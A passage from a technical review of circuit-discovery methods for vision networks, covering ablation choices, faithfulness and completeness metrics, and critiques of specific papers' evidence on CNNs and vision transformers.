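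To measure necessity, researchers apply the same formula to the rest of the network instead of the circuit. If the logit is 4 after removing the circuit, the result is $(4-2)/(12-2) = 0.2$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) gives both formulas and calls the second "completeness", so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the earlier example of a network that outputs the larger of two equal signals, a circuit containing one signal scores 1 on both.

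### Zero and mean ablation

The result depends on what replaces an ablated unit's activation, usually zero (*zero ablation*) or the unit's average over a set of images (*mean ablation*). Suppose the sparrow logit is the sum of contributions from two units. Unit $a$, the circuit, contributes 6 on this photograph and 1 on average. Unit $b$, outside the circuit, contributes the same amount on every image. The table gives the faithfulness score when that amount is 4 and when it is −2.

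| Contribution of $b$ | Ablation | Full network | Circuit alone | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | zero | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | mean | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.0 |
| −2 | zero | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| −2 | mean | 4 | 4 | −1 | 1.0 |

Unit $b$ carries no information about the photograph, and mean ablation correctly treats it as uninformative. Zero ablation treats it as missing evidence in one case. In the other case, the unit was lowering the logit, so removing it makes the circuit alone score higher than the full network.

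Both effects occur in practice. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that faithfulness rises above 1 when the neurons outside a circuit suppress the output on balance. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the circuits it had found in a language model and replaced everything else. The model kept 33% of its predictions when the replacements were zeros, but 3% when they were activations from another input. The figure was higher with zeros because they deleted the components that opposed each prediction.

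Zero ablation can also exaggerate how much a network needs a component. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) tested registers, which are extra slots in a vision transformer that don't correspond to any image patch. Setting them to zero in one model lowered ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy was 62.1% when they were replaced with average values and 62.0% with values from other images. The model needed plausible values in the registers, but not the ones computed from the image it was classifying. Zeros are less unusual in a convolutional network because its ReLUs output them constantly, but the ReLUs would never zero 90% of a layer's active neurons at once.

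If the average comes only from photographs of sparrows, the ablated units still carry evidence for "sparrow", which raises $m(0)$ and can leave little for the circuit to explain. In experiments on a language model, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a published circuit's faithfulness rose steadily with the number of examples in the average, and also changed when the experimenters ablated connections instead of units.

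In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace a component with the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss. This avoids an arbitrary choice of constant, but it also gives the rest of the network the most favourable one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves, for vision networks standard in formal verification research, that a circuit stays faithful for every replacement value in a continuous range.

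### Preserving a single feature

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez ask how much of a network is needed to compute one internal feature, which they define as the output of one convolutional filter. They prune *kernels*, the small grids of weights that each connect one channel to a channel in the next layer, so their circuits consist of connections. They look for the smallest set of kernels that leaves the feature's response nearly unchanged, and they don't retrain any weights.

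They compared three ways of scoring kernels. *ActGrad* multiplies each activation that a kernel produces by the gradient of the feature with respect to it, then averages the absolute values over all positions:

$$S = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|.$$

This is the NeuronMCT rule applied to connections. *SNIP* does the same with the kernel's weights instead of its activations. *FORCE* repeats SNIP while pruning in stages, since a kernel's importance may change once others are removed. One baseline selected kernels by the size of their weights, and the other selected them at random.

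Hamblin and colleagues pruned circuits in AlexNet (an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers), VGG11, Inception, ResNet18 and a version of AlexNet trained to have many weights near zero. In each network, they chose 60 random filters and pruned the kernels that could affect each filter at 13 levels, keeping between 99% and 0.1% of them. They scored each circuit by the absolute correlation between its activations and the original filter's over 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class.

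The three gradient-based criteria did about equally well, and all beat weight magnitude and random pruning. Weight magnitude is a poor guide because a kernel with large weights may matter a great deal to the network's task but not at all to the feature being studied. Features varied widely in how much pruning they tolerated. With half of the kernels kept, all 896 filters in the last three layers of the sparser AlexNet still had correlations above 0.99. With a fifth or less, some correlations collapsed, while others stayed high even at 0.1%. One AlexNet filter with 12,864 preceding kernels needed only 13 to give a highly correlated response. The resulting diagram was small enough to read, and the filter seemed to detect a magenta dot to the right of centre.

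A circuit can have a high correlation with the original activations without reproducing them. If the original activations on three images are 1, 2 and 3, a circuit that outputs 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets a perfect absolute correlation, although its responses are between three and thirty times weaker and run in the opposite direction, so later layers would receive very different inputs. Hamblin and colleagues also appear to have scored the circuits on the same 2,000 images they used to choose the kernels, which may have inflated the correlations somewhat. There is little room for overfitting with 13 kernels, but more with thousands.

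A second experiment had a better control. One AlexNet filter responded both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues pruned one circuit to preserve its response to terriers and another to preserve its response to cylinders. Pruning removed the other response from each circuit well before the one it was meant to preserve, and the two circuits shared most of their kernels only in the first layer. When the researchers split the same images at random into two mixed groups, the resulting circuits behaved alike and overlapped heavily. So the separation came from the difference between terriers and cylinders, not from pruning on different sets of images.

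### Category circuits in AlexNet

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extend this method from single filters to AlexNet's 1,000 output classes. They score every weight by activation times gradient, averaged over a few training images, and remove the lowest-scoring weights until accuracy falls below a threshold. To measure accuracy, they take the class's logit from the pruned circuit and the other 999 from the full network. This measure rewards recognising the class and penalises false alarms, so a circuit can't score well by always giving its class a high logit.

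On new images the circuits averaged 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network. Retraining a constant added to each circuit's class logit helped the circuits reach this average, because pruning tends to shift all of the logit's values up or down. Andrade and Konkle give the average "sparsity" as 45.3%, which could be the share of weights kept or the share removed. Either way, the circuits keep roughly half of the network.

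A year later, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, reduced this to 6%, with circuits that were 2% more accurate than the unpruned network. They prune positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance, and they choose how much to remove from each layer based on how much damage the removal does. The circuits keep about 93% of the weights in the first layer and 5.2% in the sixth. In that layer, the median connection appears in only 3 of the 1,000 circuits.

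Part of the improvement may come from pruning both positive and negative connections. A method that removes mostly negative connections can leave neurons active that the full network would suppress, as in the four-neuron example. The evidence concerns only whether the 6% of connections kept for a category are sufficient. Deleting them from the intact network would show whether AlexNet needs them or has others that do the same job.

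### Training a second network to choose the pathway

Distillation guided routing searches for a new pathway on every image. Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, instead train a separate network, GEN-CNP, to predict pathways for a whole dataset. It takes the classifier's activations after each ReLU and works in three steps:

1. Small convolutional blocks shrink the activations of every layer to the same resolution.
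2. A shared network assigns importance to the patterns in all layers together, so that information about the class in late layers can affect the choice of neurons in early ones.
3. Decoders expand the result to each layer's original size and round it to zeros and ones.

Nobody knows the correct pathways, so GEN-CNP learns from the classifier's own output. With $H(X)$ for the classifier's prediction on image $X$, $A$ for its activations and $P$ for the pathway, training minimises

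$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(H(X;\,P\odot A),\,H(X)\big) + \beta\,\|P\|_2^2.$$

The first term penalises predictions that differ from the original, and the second penalises large pathways. Harder images can get larger pathways, whereas the earlier methods in the comparison keep the same share of neurons for every image.

Lin and colleagues evaluate pathways with three main metrics besides accuracy. Let $y_i$ be the full network's confidence on image $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the confidence with only the pathway.

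- *ICr*, the increase-in-confidence rate, is the share of images on which the pathway predicts the same class as the full network with more confidence.
- *mIC*, the mean increase in confidence, adds up $\hat y_i - y_i$ over those images and divides by the number of images $n$. A companion metric, mDC, does the same for decreases.
- *acIOU* is the average overlap between the pathways of two images of the same class, measured as the number of neurons they share divided by the number in either. Pathways with neurons 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 5, 6 have an overlap of 2/6.

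The table gives the results for AlexNet in per cent. The full network's accuracy was 77.46% on CIFAR-10 and 99.93% on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10: ICr | mIC | Accuracy | acIOU | ImageNet: mIC | Accuracy | acIOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-CNP | 13.20 | 14.67 | 77.12 | 17.99 | 3.09 | 99.18 | 59.96 |
| Guided routing, gates started at 1 | 1.49 | 12.82 | 76.79 | 15.64 | 1.07 | 97.93 | 19.36 |
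| Guided routing, random start | 0.01 | 5.79 | 77.11 | 8.95 | 1.15 | 97.89 | 19.40 |
| NeuronIntGrad | 0.02 | 6.17 | 77.28 | 10.25 | 0.00 | 89.81 | 18.68 |
| NeuronMCT | 0.02 | 5.37 | 77.22 | 9.85 | 0.00 | 89.47 | 18.71 |
| Largest activations | 1.30 | 6.76 | 38.70 | 1.78 | 0.00 | 26.07 | 0.00 |
| Greedy pruning | 6.31 | 0.80 | 38.87 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8.39 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

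On CIFAR-10, five methods preserve accuracy almost perfectly, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. GEN-CNP leads on mIC, ICr and acIOU, but mIC exceeds ICr in six of the eight rows. Their definitions rule this out, because no image can gain more than 100 points of confidence. The numbers would make sense if Lin and colleagues averaged the gains only over the images that gained confidence. In that case, NeuronMCT's mIC of 5.37 would be an average over 0.02% of the 10,000 test images, or about two images.

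Higher confidence is also an odd requirement for a faithful pathway, which should reproduce the network's confidence, not exceed it. Decreases in confidence are better evidence for GEN-CNP, whose mDC on CIFAR-10 was 14.40, against 47.98 for guided routing started at 1 and 55.30 for NeuronMCT. But GEN-CNP is trained to match the pathway's output to the network's, while NeuronMCT only ranks neurons. Khakzar and colleagues criticised this training goal because a pathway can match the output through neurons that were dead in the intact network. Counting dead neurons in GEN-CNP's pathways would show whether this happens.

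The acIOU scores show that GEN-CNP picks neurons more consistently across similar images. But a method that returned the same pathway for every image would score 100%, so the scores don't show whether the neurons are the right ones.

The ImageNet results are weak evidence about ordinary ImageNet classifiers. To save computation, Lin and colleagues shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and trained and tested the classifiers on the same validation images. The classifiers reached 99.93% accuracy because they had largely memorised these images, and classifying a memorised image may require a different pathway from classifying a new one.

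They also deleted each method's pathway from the ImageNet VGG-11 and measured the accuracy of what was left. Accuracy was at most 0.17% after deleting GEN-CNP's pathways, and it was also below 1% for NeuronMCT, NeuronIntGrad and guided routing started at 1. Guided routing with a random start was the exception. Its pathways had an accuracy of 99.94% on their own, which would have ranked them among the best if only sufficiency had been tested, yet the network still reached 88% to 89% without them. This fits the earlier finding that random starts lead the method towards neurons that were inactive on the original image, because deleting an inactive neuron changes nothing.

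### Deleting the circuit for a concept

Some circuits are meant to detect a part or property of an image rather than a whole class. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, find them with *cross-layer attribution*. For each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, they multiply the earlier neuron's activation by its gradient effect on the later one and average the product over example images. They then choose a fixed number of neurons per layer and revise the choice layer by layer until the selected neurons have the strongest links with one another. Given 100 photographs of cars, the method recovered all the neurons in a car circuit that other researchers had found by hand in InceptionV1, plus several others.

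The method was tested on InceptionV1, fine-tuned on a dataset in which each class combines two ImageNet objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. A correct "tabby" circuit should matter to every class that contains a tabby and to no other. Removing a circuit meant zeroing its neurons in one layer, then restoring all neurons outside the circuit in the next layer to their original activations. This limits the effect to the circuit's own connections, whereas the effect of ordinary ablation spreads to everything downstream.

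Removing random neurons, or those with the largest weights, had almost no effect. Removing the most active neurons lowered accuracy on the classes containing the concept, and removing the cross-layer circuit lowered it much further. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly. With the sports-car circuit removed, the network divided its probability for pictures of a sports car and a loafer about equally among all the classes that contain a loafer. It apparently could no longer recognize the car but still recognized the shoe, which is more convincing evidence for the circuit than a general fall in accuracy would be.

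Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, look for many smaller circuits in a single photograph. A picture of a scoreboard gave 17, among them circuits for the sky, flags and a clock. Each starts from a neuron whose activation on this photograph is in the top 1% across the dataset, and grows forward through the network. To add a neuron, the method requires high values on two scores:

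- The *neuron sensitivity score* measures how far the next neuron's activation falls when the current one is set to zero. The method ignores increases and divides each fall by the total over the layer.
- The *semantic flow score* compares the images that activate the two neurons most. If 4 of the current neuron's top 10 images are also among the next neuron's top 10, the score is 0.4.

The sensitivity score alone can link neurons that respond to unrelated things, and the semantic flow score is there to exclude such pairs.

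In their main test, Kwon and colleagues recorded the average logit on 100 random ImageNet photographs after three kinds of ablation, each with the same number of neurons.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside the circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
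| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

On ResNet-50, removing the circuits lowers the logit by 10.76, about seven times as much as removing random neurons. The contrast is weakest on MobileNetV3, where the drops are 4.39 for the circuits and 2.33 for random neurons. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are faithful and complete, but all of these experiments delete neurons rather than run the circuits alone. Removing a few neurons from outside a circuit disrupts the network much less than removing everything outside it. The table therefore supports the claim that the circuits are necessary, but whether they are sufficient remains untested. The normalised score can't be computed because $m(C)$ and $m(0)$ are missing.

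The random control is also weaker than it looks. A neuron joins a circuit only if its activation falls when the preceding neuron is silenced, so in a ReLU network it must have been active. A random selection includes inactive neurons, and deleting those has no effect. Although the two groups have equal numbers of neurons, zeroing the circuit probably changes the network's activations far more.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced the output of one block of a network with its average. They compared this with a change of exactly the same size at the same place, shuffled among the channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the real ablation lowered the accuracy of the transformer DeiT-Small by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did. In MambaVision-T,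 a hybrid network, the two did almost identical damage, with an average difference between −0.044 and 0.016 points. The damage there depended mostly on where the change was made. The same control would suit Granular Concept Circuits. Rajaram and colleagues came closer to it when they compared their circuits with the most active neurons, which are also damaging to silence.

Kwon and colleagues compared their method with that of Rajaram and colleagues on the last block of ResNet-50 by removing and restoring connections in order of importance, much as deletion and insertion tests do with pixels. The older method produced slightly steeper curves, so it ranked the connections at least as well. Kwon and colleagues respond that their method has a different aim, since it separates a photograph into many concepts while the older one returns a single circuit.

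That advantage would be useful for birds, where a circuit for a red breast explains more than a circuit for "bird". But the evidence on CUB-200-2011 is a diagram of a circuit that starts with red and orange on part of the bird and widens, layer by layer, to the whole animal. In a user study, over 90% of the 33 participants found the connections in such diagrams appropriate, which makes them plausible. The study did not include an ablation of the bird circuit to test whether the predicted species would change.

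## Circuit tests in vision transformers

Most circuit tests in convolutional networks ablate whole channels or neurons. In a vision transformer, researchers can also ablate single connections between components.

### Connections in the residual stream

ViT-B/16 represents each of a photograph's 196 patches as a list of 768 numbers. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block. Żukowska and colleagues write the residual stream, the running sum of all outputs, after layer $\ell$ as

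$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_h a_h^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)},$$

where $a_h^{(\ell)}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ the output of the MLP block. Every component therefore has a separate connection to each later one, for example from a head in layer 2 to the MLP block in layer 5.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small, a language model that, like ViT-B, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Żukowska and colleagues reduce the number by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input. Counted the same way, ViT-B then has 2,041 connections, so a circuit that keeps 10% of them has about 200. But the circuit can't show which heads in a layer used a given connection.

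*Layer normalisation* rescales the sum to a standard spread before a component uses it, so the effect of one contribution depends on the others. If a signal of 1 is part of a sum with a spread of 4, the component receives it as 0.25. But if an ablation removes most of the other contributions and the spread falls to 1, the component receives it as 1, four times as much. Layer normalisation can also suppress differences in the logits, which is why Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead when they ablated circuits in transformers.

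### Activation patching and its approximations

*Activation patching* takes its replacement values from a run of the network on a second, *corrupted* input. In a language task used by Hanna and colleagues, the original text is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted text has "key" instead of "keys". For a photograph of a bird on a branch, the corrupted input could be the same branch without the bird. To test a circuit, the experimenter runs the network on the original and gives each component $v$ the input

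$$\sum_{u}\big[\,i_{uv}\,z_u + (1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\,\big],$$

where $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted input, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. With every connection in the circuit, this is the ordinary run on the original. With none, it is the run on the corrupted input.

Researchers can find a circuit by patching each connection separately and recording how much the output changes, but this takes a run for every connection. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), the method of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates all the changes at once from gradients. For a loss $L$, such as the negative of the class logit, the estimated effect of patching the connection from $u$ to $v$ on the original input $x$ is

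$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(x).$$

The first factor is the change in $u$'s output, and the second is how sensitive the loss is to $v$'s input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection.

Like a gradient map, EAP fails where the output is flat. In the earlier example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 with its input and then stays flat, let the input be an activation $a$ that is 2 on the original and 0 on the corrupted input. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but EAP gives the connection a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues' version, *EAP-IG*, borrows the remedy from integrated gradients and averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two inputs:

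$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

If the activation rises evenly along the blend, $a$ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 over five steps. The gradient of the output is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the estimated change is $-2 \times 0.4 = -0.8$, compared with a true change of −1.

The blending also allows losses that EAP can't use. One common loss measures how far the patched network's probabilities are from the original ones. On the original input this distance is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero. But *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that both methods need a corrupted input that matches the original, and that someone has to make one for photographs.

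Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with EAP on six language tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. The gaps were largest on two tasks. On one of these, choosing between "is" and "are", EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. Real patching was sometimes much better than either approximation. On a task that requires tracking names, its circuits soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those of EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6.

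Even real patching can mislead if it scores each connection separately. In the earlier example of a network that outputs the larger of two equal signals, removing either signal alone doesn't change the output. Both connections therefore score zero, and a circuit built from the highest-scoring connections may omit both. Removing connections in sequence avoids this, because once the first signal is removed, removing the second changes the output.

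### Class circuits from inpainted photographs

Vi-CD, the method that Żukowska and colleagues published in April 2026, removes connections one at a time. For each class, it starts from 128 ImageNet photographs that the network classifies correctly. The corrupted counterparts come from a dataset in which the object is cut out and the hole filled with plausible background (*inpainting*). Vi-CD switches each connection to its activation on the inpainted picture and removes it permanently if the class logit changes by less than a threshold. Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold separately for each class, aiming for circuits that keep more than 80% of the network's performance. They score the finished circuits by accuracy because their definition of faithfulness requires a different measure from the one used for pruning.

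On ViT-B, Vi-CD circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. EAP-IG circuits had to be about ten times as large to reach similar accuracy, and using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference. EAP did little better than removing connections at random. On OpenCLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, Vi-CD also did much better than the other two methods.

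The tenfold gap has several possible causes. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching instead of measuring it, and it scores every connection with the rest of the network intact. Measuring the effect of patching each connection, with the rest still intact, would show how much each of these two differences matters. The gap may also depend on how the scores are turned into a circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) notes that taking the highest-scoring connections can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces. On one language task, a rule that kept the circuit connected raised the area under EAP-IG's faithfulness curve by 0.81.

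Because Vi-CD removes connections in sequence, it keeps one of two signals that do the same job and drops the other. A small circuit may therefore be sufficient while omitting much of what the network used. Which signal it keeps can depend on small details, and repeated runs return partly different circuits.

It is also unclear how many classes the accuracy results cover. The main text says that Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for each ImageNet class, but the appendix lists thresholds for only 20, none of them birds. Ten of these make up Imagenette, a subset chosen because its classes are easy to tell apart, and the others are a zebra, a tabby cat and eight dog breeds. Accuracy was measured only on images of the circuit's own class, as with the frog circuit for CIFAR-10.

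Inpainting keeps background cues out of the circuit. Many ImageNet photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish, and inpainting over the fish leaves the angler in both the original and the edited image. A connection that carries only information about the angler has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing and Vi-CD removes it. Żukowska and colleagues intend this because they want circuits for the object, not its surroundings. But if the network recognises tench partly by the angler's hands, the circuit leaves out part of the explanation.

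The background can still raise the circuit's accuracy. Suppose the fish adds 5 to the tench logit, the hands add 4, and the strongest rival class has a logit of 6. A circuit with only the fish's connections still gives tench a logit of 9, because the connections outside it carry activations from a picture that shows the hands. Without the hands, the logit would be 5 and the answer would be wrong. High accuracy therefore shows that the circuit is sufficient when the background is supplied, not that it can recognise a tench by itself. Accuracy with and without the background could differ greatly for birds, whose habitat is often informative.

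Vi-CD also takes far more computation. It has to patch every connection at least once, which for ViT-B means about 2,000 passes over the 128 photographs. EAP-IG with five steps needs about a dozen, counting forward and backward passes. Żukowska and colleagues say this computation is a practical limit on using Vi-CD for the largest transformers.

None of these accuracy tests removes a class circuit from the intact network. The closest experiment concerns *typographic attacks*, in which a word such as "orange" written on a picture makes OpenCLIP predict that word. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for the attacks, then subtracted the direction associated with the added text from the outputs of the circuits' components. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. They had chosen the strength of the intervention to cut the rate by about 90%, so the more informative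 result is that accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The same intervention on equally many connections outside the circuit didn't stop the attacks until it had badly damaged the network's performance. This is good evidence that the attack circuits matter, but the experiment didn't test circuits for recognizing a class.

### Circuits made of learned features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses different units. To separate the unrelated things that a single neuron can respond to, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the residual stream of each layer. This small network rewrites the activations $x$ as a combination of a few features $z$ from a large learned set:

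$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The features, averaged over all patches, become the nodes of the circuit, along with an error term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Connections link features in neighbouring layers, and the importance of the connection from $u$ to $d$ is

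$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the class logit minus the average logit and $u'$ is the median of $u$ over the dataset. The method picks the most important features in the last layer, then works backwards, choosing those with the strongest links to features it has already picked. Attention heads and MLP blocks do not appear in the circuit, so it shows which features lead to which but not the components responsible.

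The researchers evaluated circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images with three metrics. *Faithfulness* and *completeness* are the normalised scores described earlier, but with completeness subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. *Causality* measures how much ablating the circuit's features in an earlier layer weakens its later features. If two later features fall from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 3, the score is $(0.50 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375$.

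The percentages in the table are averages over circuits of many sizes. "ViT" is a transformer trained on labelled images, DINOv2 was trained on images without labels, and CLIP on images with captions.

| Circuit | Faithfulness: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP | 1 − completeness: ViT | Causality: ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 35.6 |
| Features with the highest total importance | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 94.2 | 46.9 |
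| Features linked to those already picked | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 | 93.4 | 48.6 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 99.6 | 54.5 |
| Neurons, with corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 | 94.2 | – |
| Cross-layer attribution | 56.3 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 92.5 | 57.2 |

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the correction removes and rescales parts of the backward pass. It reportedly makes circuits up to 1.6 times as faithful, which matches the result for CLIP, where faithfulness rose from 52.2% to 82.3%. On the supervised ViT, faithfulness rose by a factor of 1.27.

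The completeness score of 99.6% is weaker evidence that the circuit is necessary than it looks, because removing random features already scores 78.1%. Faithfulness separates the circuit from random ones much better. Random circuits still score about 30% on faithfulness, at least partly because the average includes circuits so large that they contain every feature.

The researchers cap each score at 1 before averaging. Otherwise, scores above 1 could hide failures at other circuit sizes. A method that scores 0.5 with a small circuit and 1.5 with a larger one would average a perfect 1.0, although neither circuit behaves like the network. The cap lowers the average to 0.75, but the larger circuit still scores a perfect 1 for a result that is 50% too high.

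The last row shows the researchers' reimplementation of the method that Rajaram and colleagues developed for convolutional networks. It has slightly higher causality than the researchers' own method on two of the three networks, but much lower faithfulness on all three. Features can therefore be strongly linked to one another and still contribute little to the class score.

These circuits can include background features. In a photograph of a hummingbird, the circuit contained a feature for bird feeders. Vi-CD would probably miss it, because inpainting the bird would leave the feeder in both pictures. The researchers removed one such feature for each of seven classes already known to have misleading cues. The network became better at telling pictures of the class from pictures that showed only the cue, with its score rising from 0.854 to 0.904 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. Overall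 accuracy fell by 0.1 points. A person chose which features to remove, so the result is evidence about those seven features, not about every node in the circuits.

### Whether pruned transformers have simpler circuits

Language models trained with most of their weights at zero have small circuits. *Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether removing weights from a vision transformer after training also produces small circuits. The network, DeiT-III, has 12 layers and an ImageNet accuracy of 83.7%. Zhang removed the 70% or 90% of weights with the smallest product of weight and typical input, then trained the network for two more epochs. Accuracy after this training was 80.4% and 61.5%, respectively. A control network had the extra training but no pruning.

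For each of 100 classes, Zhang learned which of 74,160 nodes a circuit needed to reproduce the network's decision about whether an image showed the class. The nodes include attention heads, MLP units and single numbers in the components' inputs and outputs. Zhang set ablated nodes to their average value. Zhang compared circuits of equal fidelity, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects agreement for chance. If a network classifies 10 of 100 images as showing the class and a circuit classifies none that way, they agree on 90% of the images, but kappa is zero.

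The answer depends on what one counts:

| Measure | Original | Extra training only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, % of nodes | 15.0 | about 15.2 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Circuit size, % of remaining weights | 22.8 | – | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Nodes shared by nearly all classes, as a fraction of circuit size | 0.177 | – | 0.184 | 0.197 |
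| How well single neurons separate classes | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

The weights of the pruned networks split much more cleanly into modules. Their circuits also contained far fewer weights. After 70% pruning, they held 24.2% of the remaining weights, or about 7% of the original number. But pruning removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights rose slightly. The circuits were also slightly larger than the original network's when measured in nodes, and only 31 of the 100 classes had a smaller circuit after 70% pruning. The circuits did not become more separate either, as the share of nodes common to nearly all classes rose a little.

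The extra training affected neurons more than pruning did. Without pruning, it lowered the neurons' class-separation score from 0.853 to 0.773. The 70% pruned network, which had the same training, scored 0.791. Attribution maps did not indicate simpler decisions either. Across classes, changes in circuit size were not clearly related to changes in any of these measures.

The differences in circuit size are small enough for details of the method to matter. Ablating nodes reduces the spread of the residual stream, and layer normalisation then amplifies what remains, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang prevented this by never letting layer normalisation divide by less than the spread in the intact network. Without that rule, the pruned networks' circuits were slightly smaller than the original's, though the differences were within the margin of error. The order of the training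 images mattered even more. When all images of the class came first, the circuits of one 90% pruned network were 6.1 percentage points larger than the original's, compared with 1.5 points when the images were shuffled.

Zhang also found that learned circuits can do things the network does not. When trained on labels instead of the network's decisions, circuits with 19% of the nodes learned to label images of an unrelated class as the target class, with 92.9% accuracy on new images. A circuit's accuracy on the labels is therefore poor evidence that the intact network computes the same thing, which is why Zhang trained circuits to match the network's decisions.

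A final experiment tested whether the original network's circuits contained weights that mattered to their classes. Zhang removed 70% of the weights without further training, then restored only those in one class's circuit, on average 3.6% of the weights in the network's layers. This undid 93% of the damage to the class's log-probability, summed over classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, from random nodes, or with similar pruning scores undid at most 42%. For the American alligator, pruning cut accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the class's circuit brought it back to 92%. The best of five simpler methods of choosing weights for a class undid 65% of the damage, so the circuits contain information that those methods don't capture. Zhang did not run this test on the circuits of the pruned networks.

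## Whether a circuit is stable, class-specific and part of the original network

Several methods find small circuits that match or beat the accuracy of the full network, but the usual sufficiency tests can miss three faults in these circuits. A different set of photographs might have led to a different circuit. A circuit for "bird" might label every picture "bird". A circuit's accuracy might also come from the search that selected it rather than from anything the network had learned.

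### Keeping what nearly every subset selects

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs an ordinary discovery method on many random subsets of the photographs and keeps only the components that the method selects almost every time. In ResNet-101, the components are 3,840 channels. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, the method scores the channels on 50 photographs and selects the highest-scoring share in each of the network's four stages.

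Anani and colleagues delete each photograph with probability $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which leaves 20 on average, and run the method on the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times. A channel enters the circuit only if a statistical test shows that the method would select it on more than a share $\tau = 0.95$ of all possible random subsets. They store the scores for each photograph, so 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one.

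The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the set of photographs, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one of them:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the ratio is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.6 = 1.17$, which rounds down to $r = 1$.

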